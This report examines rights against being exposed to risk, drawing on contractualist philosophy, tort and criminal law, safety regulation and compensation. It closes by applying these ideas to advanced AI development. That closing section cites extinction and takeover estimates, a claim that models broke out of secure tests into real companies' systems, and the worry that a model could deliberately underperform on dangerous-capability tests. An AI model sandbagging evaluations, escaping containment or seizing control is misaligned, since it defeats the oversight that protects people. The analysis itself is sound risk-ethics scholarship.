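Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names we know. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

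| | Each child's prospects beforehand | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 8 | All survive, each with a paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | About 1,000 die, the rest are healthy |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for the other 1,000 | 1,000 die, the rest are healthy |

On the *ex post* view, we should choose Vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2. If Ann were the only patient and we cared only about her, we would give her Vaccine 2, since 9.99 is better than 8. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We can't say that to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would doom, so Frick thinks Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3.

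The same argument can justify the plant. If it brings each resident benefits worth $300 a year, and the risk is equivalent to a loss of $100, it is a good bet for all 20,000 of them. An *ex post* contractualist would instead consider the complaint of someone who dies in a leak. As Zameska explains, on this view an outcome counts in full however improbable it is, so the 95% chance that the plant never leaks would not weaken the complaint. But driving and flying also kill people, who lose far more than any passenger gains. The *ex post* view could therefore bring back the paralysis problem, unless its defenders can amend the view.

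Rüger nevertheless defends an amended *ex post* view, because he thinks Frick puts too much weight on whether we know who the victims are. In one of his examples, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at Zeta's box, which has thin glass, or at the other 25. Zeta will die if he shoots at hers. The thicker glass of the others will stop the bullets but leave the hostages disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. Contractualists will say that you should save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the one with thin glass. Each hostage's prospects are about 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the *ex ante* view, you should now let him kill the person in the thin-glass box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

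A variation on the plant raises the same problem. Suppose it never leaks but gives off a vapour that will kill the ten residents who have a rare gene. The company tested everyone but lost the results. Each resident has a one in 2,000 chance of being a victim, the same as the total risk from the leaky plant over 50 years. If the benefits are also the same, the *ex ante* view permits the company to run the plant, but the company would have to stop if someone found the test results.

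Frick partly answers this. He says we may use a vaccine that would fail for children whom only a very expensive test could identify, because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out more. That suggests the company could not excuse itself by refusing to pay for a cheap blood test. Knowing who is at risk also usually matters in practice, because the company could then offer to move those ten people away. But neither point resolves the case of Rüger's hostages, because nobody can identify or move them.

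*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting each person's complaint by the *objective* risk rather than by the risk given our evidence. The ten residents with the gene could then object as strongly as if the company knew their names. This seems right, but the proposal is harder to apply to the leak. If a valve already has a hidden crack that is certain to make it fail, the objective risk is much higher than any engineer could have discovered. The company might then act wrongly despite taking every reasonable precaution, as Thomson's man did when he flipped his light switch. Rüger also doubts that such objective probabilities exist.

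Suikkanen instead proposes counting both kinds of complaint, comparing the harms people actually suffer as well as the risks they have to live with. This would give the families of the dead grounds to object even if the plant's expected benefits had outweighed its risks for everyone. The difficulty is giving their objection enough weight to matter, but not so much that driving becomes impermissible.

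*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that compensation is a further problem for the *ex ante* view. If the plant was a good bet for every resident even without insurance, it is unclear why the company should owe anything more to the residents who are harmed. Frick could reply that the residents might reasonably insist on a better bet that includes insurance, if the company could afford it. Steigleder does not need to show that they would insist, because on his account the plant's risk is justified only if society supports the people the plant harms.

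## What the law already forbids, and what a right against risk would cost industry

Criminal law often punishes people who endanger others, even if nobody gets hurt, while negligence law usually doesn't compensate people who were put at risk but not harmed. Existing law doesn't settle which moral rights people have, but it contains working versions of several rights that philosophers have proposed, so we can see what each one forbids and estimate what it costs.

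### Reckless endangerment

In much of the United States, the roulette player commits a crime by pulling the trigger, even if the chamber is empty. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adapt, contains a general offence of recklessly endangering another person. Before that, most jurisdictions had dealt with such conduct ad hoc, according to the commentary the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its version of the offence. Pennsylvania and New York both have endangerment offences that require no injury. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* covers reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* makes it a felony to create a grave risk of death with "depraved indifference to human life".

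The words "may place" matter if the cylinder has already stopped at an empty chamber and the sleeper is in no real danger. The Model Penal Code also presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded, so a prosecutor needn't begin by proving where the bullet was. This fits an evidence-relative idea of risk better than one based on real chances.

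Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Anna therefore commits no crime by making toast. The man who pulls the trigger of the million-chamber revolver may not commit one either, since a one in a million risk of death is hardly substantial. Smith took the fact that the state could punish such a man as a sign that he infringes a right. If Smith is correct that the state may punish him, the Code seems to leave a gap. A court might close it by treating any risk of death as substantial when the person taking it has no good reason.

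Even where the offence clearly applies, a prosecutor, not the sleeper, decides whether to bring charges, and any fine goes to the state. Thomson can therefore accept the offence as one more law against dangerous conduct, like the law against throwing logs into the highway. Civil law is a better test of whether the sleeper has a claim of his own, because the person exposed to the risk decides whether to sue.

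### Suing before anyone falls ill

In October 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered such a claim in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* and several related cases. Employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, who had then developed pleural plaques, a thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Plaques rarely cause symptoms, but they are a sign of asbestos fibres in the lungs, and the fibres can be dangerous (Lloyd's Law Reporter, *Johnston v NEI International Compuston Ltd*, 2007).

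The judges unanimously rejected the claims. According to Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques*, they held that a negligence claim requires proof of damage, and that none of symptomless plaques, the risk of future illness, or anxiety about that risk counts as damage. One worker who had become clinically depressed from worry also lost, because his employer had no reason to foresee that a person of ordinary fortitude would react that way.

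The British Asbestos Newsletter's *The End of UK Compensation for Pleural Plaques?* (2007) put the loss to people with plaques at up to £25 million a year, or £1.4 billion overall. These figures are probably low estimates of what a right to payment for exposure would cost, since many exposed workers never develop plaques. In 2009, the Scottish Parliament passed an act that made plaques grounds for a claim in Scotland, but workers there still can't sue just for having breathed asbestos dust.

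*Rothwell* seems to support the Harm Thesis, but it also fits McCarthy's rule that people who impose risks should pay only if harm follows. A worker who later gets cancer from the asbestos can still sue. Asbestos cancers often take decades to appear, though, and by then the employer may have closed and its insurer may have failed.

Some American courts allow a more limited remedy called medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a town's landfill had leaked into residents' wells. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to compensate the residents for their increased risk of disease, which nobody could quantify, but it let them recover the cost of regular medical tests. Other courts have refused even that. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker whose job had regularly covered him in asbestos dust sued for the cost of future check-ups, and the US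 Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had no symptoms. Michigan's highest court ruled similarly in a 2005 case about dioxin from a chemical plant.

Negligence law comes closest to compensating people for exposure when it awards them the cost of medical monitoring, but the award covers an expense rather than the risk itself. An exposed person can recover the cost of tests if doctors can detect the disease early, but recovers nothing if no test would help, even though the danger may then be greater.

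### A woman driving home

The US Supreme Court took up future harm more directly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had put alerts in the files of 8,185 people, labeling them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The other 6,332 faced a risk that a lender would see the alert, but no lender had.

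The court held, five to four, that these people could not claim damages. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports that the decision overturned a $60 million jury verdict, which an appeals court had already cut to $40 million. In the majority opinion, Justice Kavanaugh imagines a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the road. He writes that if she gets home safely, she would ordinarily have reason to celebrate but not to sue. Oberdiek used nearly the same case to argue that the person in danger had suffered a wrong.

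*Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that under the court's ruling a risk of future harm may still be enough for someone who wants an injunction, a court order to stop the dangerous conduct. A neighbour of a badly run factory might get a court to stop it from operating, but could not collect damages for past years in which it could have exploded but did not. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can explain why a court would grant the injunction, since even someone with a right only against harm has good reason to ask a court to prevent it.

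The decision also concerns only which disputes the Constitution lets federal courts hear, and state courts can have different rules. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that people could traditionally sue for a violation of their private rights, such as a trespass on their land, without showing any further damage. If people had a private right against risk, Kavanaugh's driver could be liable in the same way as someone who harmlessly walks across Anna's field. The majority assumed that exposure to risk is different from trespass, which Thomson also needs to show.

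### A right to life that survivors can invoke

In Europe, people who survive a danger can sometimes complain that a state breached their right to life. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004, available on BAILII), a man drove through a red light near the US embassy in Athens and refused to stop. Police officers chased him and fired at his car with revolvers, pistols and submachine guns, leaving at least sixteen bullet marks. The man, who was unarmed, spent nine days in hospital with wounds to his arm, foot, buttock and chest.

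The European Court of Human Rights found that the police had not meant to kill him and that his survival was "fortuitous". It held that Greece had violated his right to life because its rules on police firearms, which dated from the German occupation in 1943, were too vague to keep such a chase under control. The judges too assessed the shooting by the evidence the officers had at the time, and accepted that they had good reasons to think him dangerous even though he turned out to be unarmed.

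Makaratzis was not exposed to a pure risk, since several bullets hit him. The court also said that when the victim survives, it would find a violation of the right to life only in exceptional circumstances. People whom the police injure but do not kill normally have to rely on a separate ban on inhuman treatment, but Makaratzis could invoke the right to life because the shooting had also put his life at risk.

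The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) comes closer to a right against exposure. For decades, people, often members of criminal gangs, had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in part of Campania. About 2.9 million people live in the area, where cancer rates had risen, according to the court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). Although nobody could be certain how the pollution had affected any one resident, the court held that Italy had a duty to protect the applicants and had violated their right to life by doing too little.

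This right belongs to particular people, as rights do on Hohfeld's definition. Campaign groups could not bring claims for their members, and the court turned away applicants who had not shown that they or their relatives lived in the polluted areas. The risk must also meet a threshold, which the court's official summary describes as a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk". But people hold the right against the state, not against whoever dumped the waste. A resident can complain that the government failed to regulate a polluter, but that does not amount to a right that a careful factory owner impose no risk at all.

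### The cost of forbidding any risk

A right against every risk, with no exception for good reasons, would cost industry the most. The US Congress tried such a rule for one type of risk in 1958. The Delaney Clause bans any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and whatever the benefits. Pesticide residues also counted as additives if processing the crop made them more concentrated.

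The rule became stricter without anyone changing it, because chemists learned to detect far smaller traces than they could in 1958 and regulators found forbidden residues in food that had once seemed free of them. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make an exception for negligible risks, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled that the clause didn't allow one. The agency then faced having to withdraw approval from pesticides it considered safe enough. Because the clause covered only cancer, it could also keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older one that was more dangerous in other ways.

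Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause in 1996. Under the Food Quality Protection Act, regulators must instead find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure, and they normally add an extra margin of safety for children. The clause still applies to other additives and to food colours. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the dye doesn't affect people in the same way.

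Sweet manufacturers can replace a red dye fairly cheaply, but electricity would be much harder to replace. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy statement by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts each person's yearly risk of death from electricity at about one in a million. HSE adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. A general ban on imposing risks would therefore make people less safe as well as poorer. McCarthy's theory avoids this by letting small benefits justify small risks, which the Delaney Clause does not allow.

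### A limit on the risk to each person

HSE normally considers a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 unacceptable for workers. For members of the public who have to bear the risk for the sake of society, the limit is one in 10,000. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these limits, a company may impose a risk only if it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

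The upper limits cost industry very little. HSE says that they "rarely bite", because most companies already do better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about one in 13,000 for workers in farming, forestry and related industries, and one in 21,000 in construction. If people had a right only against risks above the upper limit, that right would rarely be violated.

Most of the cost comes from the duty to go further. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply this duty to plants that store dangerous chemicals. The company had to take any precaution that seemed reasonable unless the cost was *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices, and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

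The plant described earlier has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 200 of the town's 20,000 residents. A valve that halved this chance would prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, a benefit of £165,000. If the factor were ten, the company would have to install the valve even if it cost £1.65 million a year. This rule is very like McCarthy's requirement that the good of imposing a risk be much greater than the burden. Here the good is the money the company saves by leaving out the valve, and the burden is the extra danger to the residents.

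Each of those residents faces a risk of one in 100,000, which is well within the tolerable range. But HSE also has a limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The plant's leak is likely to happen once in 1,000 years, so it fails this test. The later guidance extended the limit to larger accidents by assuming that an accident four times as deadly must be four times as rare. The limit for a leak that kills 200 is therefore once in 20,000 years, and the plant's leak is twenty times as likely as that.

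HSE has a partial answer to McCarthy's objection that a threshold for each person encourages companies to spread risks thinly. But its answer doesn't depend on anybody's rights, since no single resident faces an unacceptable risk. It was also weaker in practice than on paper, because under the guidance, inspectors were not to enforce improvements when the danger was unacceptable only because of the number of people who might die. They were to look for voluntary measures at a reasonable cost.

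### The dispute over nuclear limits

A low threshold can be expensive if people treat it as a target. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce the UK government set up, argues that this has happened in the nuclear industry. Regulators assume that each sievert of radiation raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. To keep the yearly risk below one in a million, a plant must therefore expose each neighbour to less than 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

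Defenders of the 0.02 figure reply that it is only the level below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. But according to the review, companies and regulators treat it as an objective, which raises the cost of building, running and dismantling plants "for no meaningful health and safety benefit". The comparison with natural radiation doesn't by itself show that the benefit isn't meaningful. On the same assumption, 2.7 millisieverts a year carries a risk of about one in 7,400, and a company isn't entitled to add to a person's risk merely because nature imposes a larger one. The better argument is that the money spent meeting the figure could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

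The review recommended that the government itself decide which nuclear risks are tolerable. Regulators would then presume that a company has done enough once a risk is broadly acceptable. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government promised to convene a panel of independent experts. The definitions were due in June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that they were more than 90 days late.

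The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a bigger change. It would drop a 50-year-old requirement that companies reduce radiation below the legal limits where they reasonably can (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). A health physicist whom Brumfiel interviewed thought the requirement had been a fair idea but had led to ever stricter precautions, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable.

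Without that requirement, only the limits would remain, as under a simple High-Risk Thesis. The UK's legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, which carries a risk of about one in 20,000 on the usual assumption. A company that had to respect only that limit could expose its neighbours to this risk to save the price of a cheap filter, and they would surely have a reasonable complaint.

### Paying the neighbours

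A company could instead pay people for the risks it imposes on them. It could base the price on the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts this value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The figure reflects what people are willing to pay to reduce risks that could kill them, as the abstract explains, and not what anybody would accept in exchange for their life. If people will pay $14.20 to avoid a one in a million chance of death, a million such payments add up to $14.2 million and prevent one expected death.

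Suppose that a factory has 100,000 neighbours and imposes the same risk on each of them. The table shows what it would owe.

| Yearly risk of death to each neighbour | Expected deaths a year | Payment to each neighbour | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | $1.42 | $142,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | $14.20 | $1.42 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $142 | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $1,420 | $142 million |

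If the risk were one in a million, a factory with yearly sales of $500 million would pay its neighbours less than 0.3% of its revenue. If the risk were one in 10,000, the most that HSE would normally tolerate, the factory would pay 28%, and few factories could stay open. The payments would therefore discourage high risks without the need for a threshold. They would also give the company a reason to install any safety device that cost less than the payments it saved.

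The paperwork could cost the factory more than the payments. If it cost $20 to find each neighbour, estimate their exposure and send the money, the factory would spend $2 million a year to distribute $1.42 million. Paying the whole sum to the town would be cheaper, and the town could use it to fund a clinic or lower taxes, but then a resident with weak lungs might get no more than anyone else. A payment of $14.20 may also be too low, because some people who would pay only that much to get rid of a risk would want much more before they agreed to let somebody impose it.

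### Limiting what a company owes after a disaster

If the factory pays only when someone dies, it avoids most of this paperwork. But at $14.2 million a life, the leaky chemical plant would owe $2.84 billion if it killed 200 people, and it would probably go bankrupt instead of paying.

Congress faced this problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires their operators to carry insurance but limits what they owe after an accident. Each site must now have $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors each contribute up to a fixed amount, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further compensation. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme for another 40 years.

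In return, operators give up many of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. When residents of the Carolinas challenged an earlier and much lower limit, the Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Court reasoned that a guaranteed fund might be worth more to victims than the right to sue a bankrupt company for all their losses.

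But a limit on liability moves part of the risk back to the neighbours. At $14.2 million a life, $16 billion would cover about 1,100 deaths, with nothing left for evacuations or contaminated land. If the chemical company's liability stopped at $500 million and the chance of a leak were one in 1,000 each year, the company would expect to pay $500,000 a year, while the town's expected loss would be $2.84 million. The residents would bear the other $2.34 million, or $117 each. On McCarthy's theory, the company would still owe each of them something for the part its guarantee doesn't cover.

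### Who gets to enforce the right

Industry could operate under most of these rules, except the ban on any risk. British companies already work under limits on individual risk and a duty to reduce risks further, and a typical factory could afford to pay people for exposing them to a one in a million risk. The cost of a right against risk depends less on how small a risk it covers than on who may enforce it. If any of 100,000 neighbours could obtain an injunction against a one in a million risk, a single determined opponent could close the factory, whereas if an inspector enforced the same right on behalf of them all, the company may only have to make a modest improvement, such as fitting a better valve.

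However, inspectors can be lazy, short of money, or under pressure to help an industry grow. The residents of Campania went for years without the protection their government was supposed to give them. It would therefore be reasonable to let people sue when a regulator neglects a serious danger to them, even if they can't sue over every small one. Most careful companies would lose little, since the court could order only the precautions that the regulator should already have required.

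Compulsory insurance would be harder for some companies to accept. If a plant's owner had to insure against the worst accident that the evidence makes plausible, with no limit on liability, the premiums would reflect the danger to the neighbours. An ordinary factory could probably buy such cover. A company that could not find insurance it could afford would have to make its plant safer, persuade the public to take on part of the risk, or give up the project.

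## Whether building advanced AI engages the constraint before anything goes wrong

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in the back of a taxi as a canal bridge starts to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nobody sane would accept the offer. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The release would give millions of people a useful product, but Häggström thinks that releasing ever more capable models could eventually lead to one that takes control of the world from humans and perhaps kills them all.

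His argument assumes that machines can become much better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, that this may happen soon, and that such a machine could have goals very different from ours unless its makers know how to prevent it. Even if he is right, the comparison with the taxi is loose, because the passengers know the odds and nobody has reliable odds for a new model. The potential losses and gains from AI are also much larger.

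Häggström doesn't demand that the risk be zero. Even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ would not bother him, but one in a million is harder to dismiss because, with eight billion people at risk, it means 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this number a lot of weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, since philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

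The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI development. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that other dangers threaten us anyway and that AI might save us from them. A 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all falls below half at the 35th release (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493). To keep the total risk of 35 releases under 2%, each would have to carry a risk of less than about one in 1,700.

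This arithmetic assumes that every release carries a fresh 2% risk, however well the earlier ones went. That assumption could overstate or understate the danger. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods still work on very capable systems, 35 equally capable models might together be hardly more dangerous than one. But later models are usually more capable, so a run of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

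### How large people think the risk is

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the median on the ground that differently worded questions produced similar answers, though one produced 10%. This is good evidence that many researchers hold the opinion, but not that it is correct.

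A more recent panel gave lower figures for a more specific event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If nobody can tell who would die, each person's risk of death is at least a tenth of the chance of the catastrophe. The last two columns of the table show this minimum risk, based on the median forecasts.

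| AI progress | Period | Chance of catastrophe | Lowest risk to each person | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | To 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Slow | To 2100 | 2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Rapid | To 2030 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Rapid | To 2100 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 7,500 |

Some people close to the developers give much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training models on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he began a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, as he uses the term, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen facing the US military. He thinks many people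 would probably die. He puts the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. The company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus is weaker evidence than the personal estimates, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

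Critics think such talk exaggerates the danger and serves the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that executives draw attention to future catastrophes so that present harms look small and only the companies seem able to control their products. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new models in 2023 and that none of them kept to it. That is a fair reason to distrust their sincerity, but whether a danger is real doesn't depend on who profits from talking about it. Christiano is also asking the companies to give up a great deal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

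In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, other critics say that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and threats to workers' rights. Experts disagree about what to worry about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. But the critics' objection is about priorities, and it could be sound even if the risk of catastrophe were 10%.

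### What each account implies while nobody has died

Philosophers developed the accounts of risk above with guns, cars and chemicals in mind. The verdicts on AI below are this report's inferences from those accounts. They address only whether a developer infringes a right, not whether consent or great benefits could justify the infringement.

| Account | Does a developer infringe a right now? | On what estimate? |
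|---|---|---|
| Thomson | No, but it acts wrongly if the risk is high and unjustified | A high one, with no agreed figure |
| McCarthy | Yes, everyone's | Any above zero |
| High-Risk Thesis, by probability | Yes, everyone's | Any above the threshold for each person |
| Normic High-Risk Thesis | Yes, if a catastrophe would need no special explanation | No figure settles it |
| Oberdiek | Only if the risk is unjustifiable to someone | The benefits matter too |

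People may be exposed to risk before a model is released. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model to test it, which exposes its own staff to whatever the model can do. Outsiders can be exposed too. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, noted in a post Nolan quotes that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and into real companies' systems without being asked to.

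On Thomson's account, developers who have not yet harmed anyone have not infringed anyone's right against harm. She could still say they act wrongly if they impose a high risk of death without a good enough reason. If the risk is low, it is harder for her to say this. She explains the log case by saying that throwing the log was illegal, but that explanation does not apply where the law allows a company to train a more powerful model.

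However, Thomson also holds that what we ought to do depends on what will actually happen. If a model that a company is training today will kill people, then by her Means Principle those people already have a right that the company not train it. On her view, they have no such right if the catastrophe never happens. The company might therefore be infringing billions of rights now without anybody being able to tell, and if the catastrophe does happen, there may be no survivors to object.

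Her view still gives developers a reason for caution, because an act that might kill people might infringe their right not to be killed. Under Barrington's rounding rule, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as 8,000 killings, which is far too many to ignore.

McCarthy's account gives the simplest answer. If every risk infringes a right, a developer infringes everyone's rights unless the chance of harm is exactly zero, and even most sceptics would not claim that the chance is zero. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a deontologist can hardly oppose AI on this ground without hypocrisy, since we raise other people's risk of death when we drive to work, and playing outside could in principle spread a disease that wipes out humanity. This is the paralysis problem again, and McCarthy can answer it with his sliding scale, on which a 1% risk of extinction needs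 ten thousand times as much justification as a one-in-a-million risk of it.

McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation. Even for lesser catastrophes, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the losses. Paying everyone directly for bearing a one in a million risk of extinction would cost $14.20 per person, or about $114 billion in total, at the US government's figure of $14.2 million per life. A 1% risk would cost $142,000 per person, or about ten times the world's annual output in total.

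### One risk that everyone shares

The chemical in the river was a problem for the High-Risk Thesis because the risk to each person was small even though a death was likely. The risk of extinction doesn't raise this problem, because a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would also be a 1% risk to each person. That is a thousand times the one in 100,000 that McCarthy assumed to be high. By that threshold, all four of the panel's estimates in the first table imply that AI development as a whole imposes a high risk on everyone.

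Other thresholds fall between the estimates. The panel's figures imply a minimum risk below HSE's yearly limit of one in 10,000 for the public if progress is slow, and above it if progress is rapid. This assumes that only a tenth of humanity would die.

Smaller AI disasters are more like the river. In the same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If the event would kill 50 people and everyone were equally likely to be among them, each of the world's eight billion people would have about a one in 260 million chance of dying in it. Somebody will probably die, but on the High-Risk Thesis no individual has a complaint beforehand. The thesis therefore implies that people have a right against the larger disaster but not the smaller one, even though experts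 think the smaller one is more likely.

### Whether a takeover would need explaining

Under the Smith version of the High-Risk Thesis, the level of risk depends on how abnormal the harm would be. Arguably, an AI takeover would be very abnormal. Companies have released many models and none has taken over, so if one did, we would want to know why testing didn't reveal the danger, why nobody noticed and why nobody could switch it off.

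But that describes the act as releasing another chatbot. A developer might instead describe it as training a system more capable than any human, using methods that Marks says can only "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour. Hubinger adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. If the system described this way escaped control, the escape would not be hard to explain. This description seems fairer for a company trying to build such a system, while the chatbot description seems fairer for one releasing a slightly better translator.

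Thorough testing could change the answer, as in Smith's radon example, but Häggström doubts that current AI tests can give enough assurance. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use, and a clever enough model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If he is right, passing the tests does little to make a catastrophe abnormal.

The normic account also makes the number of releases irrelevant, like the number of Sunday drives. If a catastrophe would be abnormal enough after each of 35 releases, then none of them infringes a right, even if each has a 2% chance of causing extinction and the chance over the whole series is more than a half. This is a serious problem for the theory. Smith's best reply is that nobody could reasonably think a release had a 2% chance of causing extinction and still think that a catastrophe would need much explaining.

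### Whether people have already lost something

The danger from AI fits Oberdiek's account of lost options poorly, because the danger is the same whichever path a person takes. In that respect, it is more like the surgeon's sponge than the hidden trap.

The risk from advanced AI may still make some plans less safe than others. A student who spends ten years training as a surgeon, or a couple who save for a pension, rely on the world lasting long enough for them to benefit. If Hubinger is right about the next decade, such plans have become riskier than spending the money now, whether or not the people who make them have heard of AI. That is a real loss of the kind Oberdiek describes. But the couple would surely object more to the risk of dying than to the risk to their pension. Rowe would deny that the risk has harmed them at all.

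Oberdiek's account is better suited to a takeover in which nobody dies. Such a takeover might harm nobody in the narrow sense that McCarthy and Smith use, but people would lose control over how they live. Oberdiek requires people to describe the risks they impose in the gravest terms, so a developer couldn't describe its work as merely improving a product. Whether the risk violates a right would still depend on whether each person could reasonably reject it, given what they stand to gain.

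### Trinity

In July 1945, the Manhattan Project detonated the first nuclear bomb in the Trinity test. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and three of them studied the question more closely. In a report dated 1946, they reached the same conclusion but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

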